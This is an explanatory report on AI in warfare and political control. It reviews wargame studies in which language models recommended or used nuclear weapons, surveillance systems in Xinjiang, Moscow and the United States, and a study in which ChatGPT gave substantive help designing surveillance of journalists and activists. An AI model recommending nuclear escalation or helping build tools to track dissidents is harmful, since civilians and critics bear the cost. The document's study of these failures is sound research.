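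Finally, using force is politically easier for a government when none of its soldiers are at risk. A president who wants to destroy a militia's camps across the border might have to choose between sending 200 commandos, of whom ten could die, and sending 50 drones. She would have to defend the commando raid to her parliament and to the soldiers' families, so she sends the drones. The militia's foreign ally then fires missiles at the drone base, killing 30 people and drawing her country into a larger war.

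Leaders can be more tempted to use force when their own troops face little danger, even without AI. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need approval from Congress to continue its air operations in Libya, partly because US forces faced so little danger. AI could increase this temptation by letting a country use many more drones than it has pilots.

### Language models as heads of state

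Researchers cannot repeat a real crisis under different conditions, so several have asked language models to play the leaders of imaginary countries.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It tested five models, all now long out of date, running ten games with each model in each of three scenarios. In each game, a single model played all eight countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences.

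All five models escalated at the start, built up their militaries, and sometimes became much more aggressive from one turn to the next. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes, while such strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time.

The finding that the models generally escalated depends partly on the scoring. A peaceful step counted as minus 2 points, a non-violent escalation as 12 and a nuclear strike as 60, so a country needed six peaceful steps to offset one non-violent escalation. Even the "neutral" scenario gave some countries conflicting goals. In limited tests, rewording the instructions made no significant difference, but the researchers acknowledge that other prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead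 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models.

Payne (2026), of King's College London, designed a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence*. Each game had two players, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which led nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they would do. Each then privately chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice did not have to match the announcement. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

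In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with a fixed final turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of them. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

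Payne also built accidents into the game, which occasionally made a nuclear-level move more extreme than the one the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 started all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a less extreme choice to the top of the scale.

The game's rules help to explain why the models did not concede. The side that made the more forceful move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again. A model's choice of nuclear weapons may therefore reflect good play under these rules rather than a preference for nuclear war.

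*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found some support for that explanation. In its experiment, models led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and could describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the model leading that country to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot rule out the rival explanation that models have learned to escalate from a literature that covers coercion much more than compromise.

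Other studies confirm that instructions matter. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the researchers framed the scenario around coercion. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that even the language a model reasons in can matter. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in a board game by choosing one move on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

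In the scenario where the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent. Several other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch almost every time in every language. The prompt mentioned no civilians, ruled out retaliation and said the leadership expected to win, so these rates are not estimates of how models would advise a real government.

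A much larger test gave less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 76 of them about escalation. In these, eight models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

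On escalation questions, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the nuclear option increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

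GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English, already winning | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | under 2% of answers |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a single one of Payne's games offered many chances to use nuclear weapons, while each of Jensen's questions offered one. Still, a headline such as "AI uses nuclear weapons in 95 percent of war games" describes results from one game and its rules, not a fixed tendency of the models.

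### Are models more warlike than people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and language models played the same wargame. The human players were 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

The players advised the US president in a standoff with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they recommended when US forces should fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they had to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Across both moves, they could choose from 21 actions.

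GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts is too simple. The models became more aggressive when they first wrote out a discussion between team members. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

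The president's orders to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated teams as strict pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. Newer models may do better, but Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

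Worryingly, the experts' recommendations did not change significantly when the researchers told them that the AI weapon was less accurate or its crew less well trained. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to assume that experts will restrain a weapon because they know it is unreliable.

No state is known to let a model decide whether to go to war, so these games do not predict how a real crisis would end. They are more useful for finding failures. If a model recommends a nuclear strike because of a deadline or a change of language, nobody should assume that its restraint in other tests will last. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that this kind of stress test is the proper use of open-ended wargames today. He thinks no language-model wargame should inform military plans or policy without an auditable case that it is safe. One reason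 is that a model may both choose the moves and decide their consequences, as in Rivera's study, where GPT-3.5 described the results of every turn.

### The danger to nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons deserve separate treatment because a single mistake could kill millions of people and leaders may have only minutes to prevent it.

Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect missile launches. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. AI might prevent some such errors by comparing readings from many sensors, but its developers have no data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

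As in the search for a few fighters among a large population, even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it raises one false alarm every ten years and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Over a thousand years, there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so 99 percent of alarms would be false. Petrov was right to doubt his alarm, but an officer who trusted the software more, or had less time, might pass such an alarm on.

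AI could also make a country fear losing its ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to make the attacker regret it, so countries hide missiles on trucks and submarines. AI can search far more images and sonar recordings for these missiles than human analysts can.

The attacker would still need an extremely high success rate to destroy every launcher. If a country has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 percent (0.9^20). At 95 percent per launcher, it is about 36 percent. Few leaders would accept those odds. The true chance could be higher, however, because a method that reveals one launcher may also reveal the others.

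The defender doesn't know how often the attacker's AI would succeed in finding its launchers and may assume the worst. It might give local commanders authority to launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Either policy makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. AI could therefore destabilize deterrence even if it cannot find the launchers, as long as the defender fears that it can.

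Such a country might also be tempted to automate its retaliation. According to Payne, experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the automation reduces human control. But if a false alarm set off such a system, the country might be unable to stop it.

In the near future, language models would most plausibly affect nuclear decisions by giving advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. Neither these promises nor a proposed US ban on AI launch decisions would prevent an aide from asking a model to draft the president's options. If the aide asked only once, nobody would know that the model might have proposed diplomacy instead of a nuclear threat on a second try. Jensen and colleagues also worry that models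 could make nuclear threats seem more normal by suggesting them so readily.

A more speculative danger is "catalytic" war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Strategists have usually imagined this third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) raises the possibility that an AI system could play this role, though there is no known case of one doing so.

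### Could AI calm a crisis?

Better information can prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. If software can scan satellite images every hour and show that a rival's missiles are still in their shelters, a worried government has less reason to strike first. Peters (2026) argues in the opinion article *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help officials understand how a crisis might escalate, but opposes letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. A model may also advise restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude identified the risk that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another game, it identified the same risk but still escalated.

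The evidence is better for the claim that unmanned systems can reduce the pressure to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The decision might have been harder if Iran had killed an American crew. Drones can also slow an exchange of fire. The captain of a ship under threat may have to fire to protect the people on board, while the commander of an unmanned boat can risk losing it and wait for orders.

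The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had military personnel play matched wargames in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone escalated less than those who lost a crewed aircraft. His research also suggests that leaders are more willing to send drones on risky missions. Unmanned systems may therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

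The calming effect also depends on nobody dying. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, the AI weapon caused Chinese casualties, and about 65 percent of the human teams that had begun with de-escalatory choices later chose aggressive ones. The researchers did not test the same mistake with a human-operated weapon, so their results cannot show whether automation made the teams' response harsher or milder.

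## How does AI help governments control their people, and how well does it work?

To suppress opposition, a government has to find its opponents, and this used to take a lot of labor. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time, and many more informers, to watch a country of 16 million. AI can take over part of this work by recognizing faces, reading license plates and combining records. China, Russia and the United States have each built a large system that does this, and the systems differ in how directly they lead to arrests.

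### Xinjiang: detention by checklist

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a policing system in Xinjiang, a region of western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a phone app that officials use to connect to it. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it to see what information it requested and what behavior triggered an alert.

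The platform tracks people's phones, cars and identity cards, and monitors their use of electricity and gas stations. Officials add details such as a person's blood type, political affiliation and "religious atmosphere". Cameras also supply data, and Sania and colleagues cite reports that some cameras are connected to software designed to recognize Uyghur faces.

The platform compares this information with a list of behavior the authorities consider suspicious. It alerts officials if somebody other than a car's registered owner buys gas for it, if a resident stays abroad for too long, or if it loses track of a phone. It also flags people who have stopped using a smartphone, who do not "socialize with neighbors", or who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". An official then investigates, often by questioning the person or searching their phone for any of 51 suspect tools, including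 WhatsApp. The official records in the app whether the case needs further police work.

The platform uses these results to produce lists of people for officials to consider for detention. Detainees have no right to a lawyer, and Human Rights Watch reports that some suffered torture. In its full report, Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps. That figure includes detentions that did not begin with an alert.

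The platform also restricts people who are not in custody, because checkpoints stop those it flags as threats. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a mall a week after his release from detention. The police advised him to avoid public places, and when he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer agreed that would be better.

Choosing whom to send to a camp seems to be the least sophisticated part of the system. According to Sania and colleagues, investigations found that detentions followed simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions. AI is more useful at an earlier stage, when it recognizes faces in far more video than the police could watch. The platform therefore offers little evidence that software can predict who will turn violent, but it does suggest that a government can detain people on a huge scale without such predictions.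 A student told Human Rights Watch that her mother was in a camp for using a SIM card that was not her own. More accurate software would not have protected the mother, because the rule was unjust.

Most of this evidence dates from 2018 and 2019, and the platform may work differently today.

### Moscow: from the metro gate to the police room

Sfera, or "Sphere", is the face-recognition system in the Moscow metro. Cameras photograph passengers at the gates, and software compares their faces with a database. If a face resembles somebody on a watch list, an operator alerts officers at the station. Court documents in *The stalker state* (2023), a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, show that police can catch someone within minutes of an alert. On September 30, 2022, an officer received a signal at 19:44 that a man on the list was walking through a station, and by 19:46 police had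 caught him on the platform.

Police used Sfera, the Moscow metro's face recognition system, before passengers could pay with their faces throughout the network, although Sania and colleagues describe it as a payment system that the authorities later turned against protesters. Moscow announced face recognition in the metro in 2018 as a way to spot wanted criminals, according to Reuters (2021). In January 2021, police used it to stop a photo blogger on his way to an opposition rally, according to Reuters' *Face control* (2021). Face payment became available throughout the network only that October, according to Moscow Transport's *The Face Pay service is fully launched at all Moscow Metro stations* (2021). In June 2022, Biometric Update, a trade publication, described Sfera as two years old, which also makes it older than the payment service.

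Sfera is still connected to the payment service through VisionLabs, which supplies software for Sfera and also supplies the payment service, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) notes. But the shift from catching criminals to catching critics is the better-supported example of repurposing.

For its 2023 investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that Moscow's cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police had detained most of them in 2021 after they joined demonstrations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began to stop known critics before they could protest, especially on public holidays. OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used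 facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions.

Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. One man was on his way to the theater with his wife and children, and a woman was taking her mother to the doctor. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none, but at least 12 had to either sign a promise not to protest or acknowledge a warning.

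In the autumn of 2022, the authorities also began using the cameras to catch men avoiding the draft. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes a woman whom the system mistakenly flagged as a draftee, using a photograph that police had taken after detaining her at an anti-war protest. Officers charged her with "discrediting the Russian army" because she had an anti-war tattoo on her palm, then let her go.

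The officers who make these arrests may not know why a person is on the list, in which case they cannot notice that the listing is a mistake. According to the International Press Institute, police who detained the journalist Ivanov knew only that Sfera had flagged him. His news outlet later traced the system's picture of him to its own Telegram post about his release after an earlier detention.

The courts have seldom helped. In the cases Reuters reviewed, about 90 percent of 153 appeals against guilty rulings failed. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolai Glukhin, whom police had tracked down after he rode the metro with a life-size cutout of a political prisoner. Russia, however, no longer complies with that court's rulings.

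### Flock: searching for cars across the United States

Flock Safety, a private company, supplies license-plate cameras to thousands of US police agencies. The cameras photograph every passing car and record its plate, color, make and model, and the time and place. These records go into a searchable database, and Flock encourages agencies to share their records with others across the country, as the digital rights group EFF explains. An officer in Texas can therefore search for a car in Illinois. Sania and colleagues report that the network covers more than 6,000 cities. Some of the cameras belong to businesses and homeowners' associations, which can informally share their data with the police.

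Police use the network to find stolen cars and suspects, so it is not in itself a system of political control. But officers generally do not need a warrant to search it, and EFF argues that this has allowed them to go well beyond specific investigations. The software requests a reason or a case number, but Sania and colleagues found that officers often enter something too vague for anyone to audit the search afterward.

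EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches of Flock Safety's camera network by over 3,900 agencies. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches related to protests, some of them about the 2025 "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. Local officers have also searched the national network on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, according to Stanley (2025), *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*. Techdirt reports that more than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without naming any crime.

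Flock Safety replies that these are isolated cases among millions of searches, and that its cameras take single images and cannot track a vehicle over time. Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is fewer than one in 10,000, but the true number could be higher because EFF could identify a protest-related search only from the officer's stated reason. The claim about tracking is less convincing, because ten images of the same plate, each with a time and a place, can show where somebody worships, whom they visit and which rally they attended.

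The logs record what officers searched for, but not what they did with the results. The evidence that Flock has harmed protesters is therefore much weaker than the evidence against Sfera, whose targets can describe being detained. Many Americans object to the cameras anyway. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that the backlash had reached state legislatures by October 2026, and that the responses included bans.

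### What language models add

The systems in Xinjiang, Moscow and the United States mostly process faces, license plates and database entries. Language models can also process what people write. The app in Xinjiang helps an official check whether WhatsApp is on a phone, but somebody still has to read the messages. Reading a million messages at five seconds each would take one person about eight months of full-time work. A language model could sort them by political opinion in a small fraction of that time and summarize the interesting ones for an officer.

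Language models can also help people build surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to send its findings to the Chinese authorities. They had also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate announcements of protests.

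Hussain and Vincent tested how readily ChatGPT would assist with such work by sending 55 plain-language requests to its public website in the spring of 2026. They did not log in and used whichever model the site offered new visitors. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the requests. One of these was for a system that would monitor journalists and activists and recommend each day what to do about them, and ChatGPT described how it would work. ChatGPT assisted with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of the seven for physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of the seven for automated systems that would need little human review.

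These results don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain and Vincent developed their requests by trial and error. They asked for one paragraph or a piece of code each time, and one person scored the answers. They did not test whether the designs would work or whether a web search would have been as useful. China's security agencies can hire engineers, so they would gain little from a paragraph about cameras. A small police force without engineers might gain more, particularly if it could keep asking questions.

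### Are democracies any different?

Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang platform, Sfera and Flock with three other systems: the facial recognition vans of British police, Israel's Lavender, and software that Amsterdam tested for detecting welfare fraud. They followed each system through ten stages, from the idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use. Their sources included procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and news investigations. They looked for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as punishing people before they act or having safeguards that are not applied in practice.

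They expected these features to depend on the type of government, but found no neat divide between democracies and autocracies. British police, for example, had wide freedom to decide when using face recognition on a crowd was proportionate. Israeli officers and American police could get around a required check by treating it as a formality.

Russia's centralized Sfera system escaped oversight because few people inside the state have the power to block it. Flock's network also escaped oversight, but because it is scattered across so many owners and users that nobody is clearly responsible for abuse, and the company cannot reliably detect abuse.

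The comparison does not show that democracies abuse such systems as often, or as badly, as autocracies do. Six cases are too few for that, and the researchers could choose only systems with enough public information in English. They also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, an approach that would find something worrying in almost any system.

Restraints on these systems seem to differ between democracies and autocracies. EFF obtained Flock's search logs through public records requests, whereas Moscow's transport department refused to tell a court about the legal status of people on Sfera's lists. Officials formally shut down only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's software, after tests found bias. But democratic governments and their suppliers are not always more open. Sania and colleagues found more public detail about the Xinjiang platform's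 technology than about Flock's, because outside investigators had exposed how the Xinjiang platform worked.

### Does face recognition prevent protest?

These cases show what the police do with AI, but not whether it reduces protest. The best evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined two sets of records. The first came from a global database based on news reports and contained 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The second contained about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which roughly 28,000 were purchases by police and other security agencies from companies that make face-recognition software.

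The researchers first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases increased little before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

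It is harder to find out whether the software then reduces unrest. Police buy more of it in restless places, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases do not affect. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local crowd gathers. The researchers used a statistical method to identify the weather in which unrest was most likely, then checked whether such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought a lot of face recognition.

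In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of this software than average, weather favorable to protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. The reduction was at least half where the police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that the police need software to make use of the video.

The researchers also tested other explanations. AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police agencies bought made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local governments. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and the estimate barely changed when they took police hiring into account.

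The result is not conclusive evidence that AI suppresses protest. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, the effect of face recognition alone was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. Software purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Police who bought more software may also have recruited more informers or threatened more organizers, which the contracts would not show. The data on incidents came from news reports, so they omit protests that no journalist covered. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

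### Who buys surveillance AI abroad?

The Chinese police's purchases also helped the companies that supplied them. In the two years after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 49 percent more software products, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) traces where such exports go, using 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 collected mostly from company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States had 215.

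| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries did. Beraja and colleagues describe weak democracies and autocracies as more likely to import it, but they mean relative to these countries' imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Weak democracies and autocracies also favored Chinese suppliers, and were especially likely to buy from them in years of domestic unrest. During unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and weak democracies and autocracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technology.

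This pattern suggests that some governments buy Chinese systems to control their opponents. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the same time, but the AI did not necessarily cause this. A president who is dismantling the courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort, and would have dismantled the courts anyway. The data also include sales to private companies and count all deals equally, so a contract for a few cameras at an airport counts as much as one for a whole capital city.

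### Do people censor themselves?

Surveillance could reduce protest by helping police detain organizers or by scaring other people into staying home. *AI-tocracy* cannot distinguish between these two mechanisms because both would appear in the data as fewer protests.

The best-known evidence of self-censorship comes from the United States and does not involve AI. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics had dropped abruptly after the news, although reading them was legal and readers had no particular reason to expect arrest. People in Moscow or Xinjiang have much more to fear, so the effect there could be larger. It is also harder to measure, because researchers cannot expect frank answers when they ask people in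 Xinjiang whether they are afraid to speak.

Fear of surveillance depends on what people believe about the software, not on how accurate it is, so a government can benefit from publicity about its surveillance, including alarmed reports by its critics.

### Less violence, or more?

A government that can quietly identify the organizers of a protest may no longer need to send riot police against the marchers. *AI-tocracy* provides some support for this idea. It finds that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But hiring is a poor measure of violence, because a smaller force that knows where its opponents live may arrest more of them.

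Other research suggests that surveillance and force often increase together. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) studied the spread of digital surveillance among Chinese counties and found that after it arrived, counties arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents can simply arrest them, so it no longer has to keep everybody fairly content. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright (2020) found that autocracies that increased digital repression also tended to use more physical violence, including torture. Their study covers censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance, and it does not prove that one form of repression leads to another, because a frightened government might turn to all of them at once.

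Xinjiang is the clearest case of surveillance and force increasing together. The surveillance platform there helped officials choose people to put in the camps. In Moscow, preventive detentions may have spared some people a beating at a demonstration, but others were held for hours on days when they had no plans to protest. Surveillance may make repression less visible and less violent while extending it to more people.

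### Why might AI fail its owners?

Systems of political control make mistakes. In October 2020, Sergey Mezhuyev reported that police had detained him in Moscow's metro after a false match, according to *Russia*, a Human Rights Watch report on the country's use of face recognition. Sania and colleagues note that the US police databases that Flock's network draws on are often out of date or wrong. Errors waste police time and can anger loyal citizens, but they do more damage to a government trying to find particular people than to one trying to frighten a population. In Xinjiang, where a document told officials that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", a false alarm may have done the authorities very little harm.

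Fear can also mislead the government. Suppose a provincial governor uses a language model to measure public opinion from social media. After the police arrest several people for complaining about food prices, everyone else stops mentioning prices. The governor sees satisfaction rise in the model's results, does nothing about prices, and is surprised when a riot breaks out. The economist Timur Kuran called this concealment of opinions "preference falsification" and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. The East German state collapsed even though its secret police had files on millions of people.

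AI might partly solve this problem by drawing on behavior that is harder to fake, such as where people travel and whom they call. But people adapt too, for example by leaving their phones at home, which is presumably why the Xinjiang platform treats a missing phone as suspicious. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI leaves autocrats better or worse informed overall.

Some people protest even though they know the government is watching. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, held up an anti-war poster in Moscow in May 2022. Police detained him twice in one day in the metro that month, and an official advised him to avoid demonstrations because he had a young child. In June he handed out badges reading "No to War". Police detained him in the metro again that month, and in August and September.

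Larger protests have also taken place under heavy surveillance. In November 2022, a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, set off demonstrations there against China's strict COVID-19 rules, and the protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. The police reportedly used phone data to trace some participants afterward. Within weeks, the government abandoned most of the rules. The protests are consistent with *AI-tocracy*, which found only that face recognition reduces unrest. Surveillance may work better against small local protests, whose participants the police can identify one by one, than against anger so widespread that people come out in several cities at once.

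### What about crime?

Governments and companies usually justify these systems as a way to fight crime, which was the official purpose of Flock, the British vans and the Xinjiang platform. The claim is plausible for license-plate readers, since a camera can help find a stolen car. But a police department that counts the arrests it made with Flock does not know how many of those suspects it would have caught anyway. To find out, it could install cameras in randomly chosen districts first and compare crime and solved cases there with those in districts still waiting for cameras.

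Researchers know more about ordinary security cameras. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 percent where cameras were present, compared with similar places without them. They found the largest effect in parking lots and no clear effect on violent crime. AI could make cameras more useful for solving crimes, as it seems to have made them more useful against protest in China.

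Even a large benefit would not justify every use of the system. A city can use plate readers to look for stolen cars without letting officers search for people who attended a rally, and after a few days it can delete records of cars that nobody is looking for. Cases are harder when the same record serves both purposes. If police keep a month of everybody's movements to solve a murder, they can also use those records to identify protesters, and only rules and the people who enforce them can stop that.

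## What changes when soldiers and police can be replaced by machines?

A ruler who wants to clear a crowded square needs generals to plan the operation, officers to pass on the order and soldiers willing to shoot, and any of them can refuse, warn the crowd or turn up late. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, explains that a government cannot antagonize its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

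Replacing soldiers and police with machines links military automation to AI-enabled political control. Surveillance software can find a government's opponents, and armed machines could then act against them with the consent of only a few commanders.

The check that soldiers and police provide by refusing or exposing illegal orders could weaken long before machines replaced all of them. Suppose each person in an illegal operation has a 1 percent chance of refusing or calling a journalist. If the operation needs 2,000 people, at least one will almost certainly do so, but if it needs only 20, the chance falls to about 18 percent. This calculation treats each decision as independent, but soldiers watch one another, so often many refuse together or none do.

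### When soldiers refused, and when they obeyed

In February 1986, after a fraudulent election in the Philippines, the defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with President Ferdinand Marcos and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds gathered around the camps and blocked the tanks that Marcos sent. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had artillery within range of one camp and orders to fire. He told headquarters he was still positioning his guns, and never fired. Marcos fled three days after the revolt began. Conscience was not the only motive for the revolt, since Marcos had discovered a coup that Enrile's allies were plotting.

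Tunisia's army helped one president put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984. It resented the task, but there were no accounts of insubordination. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) attributes this to the army being well funded, having no trouble countering the revolts and wanting to keep a president who treated it well. The paper counts the same army among those that sided with protesters in 2011, when a later president, Ben Ali, fled. The popular story that the army's commander refused an order to shoot is disputed, and the police did shoot protesters.

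Soldiers also obeyed in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, reports that Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital, on November 12, 1991, and killed more than 200 people. The article suggests that a movement may have less influence over opponents who differ from it in religion, language or culture. Most East Timorese were Catholic, while Indonesia was mainly Muslim. But a British filmmaker had recorded the massacre, and the outrage abroad helped persuade the US Congress to cut funds for training Indonesian officers. East Timor became independent in 2002. A government with obedient machines would still have to worry that its violence would be recorded and that foreign allies would react.

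Refusal has also mattered in nuclear crises. In October 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly withheld his consent when a submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might therefore benefit from insisting that adversaries keep humans in control of weapons. This could be true even for countries that distrust enemy soldiers, as long as they fear machines without compassion more.

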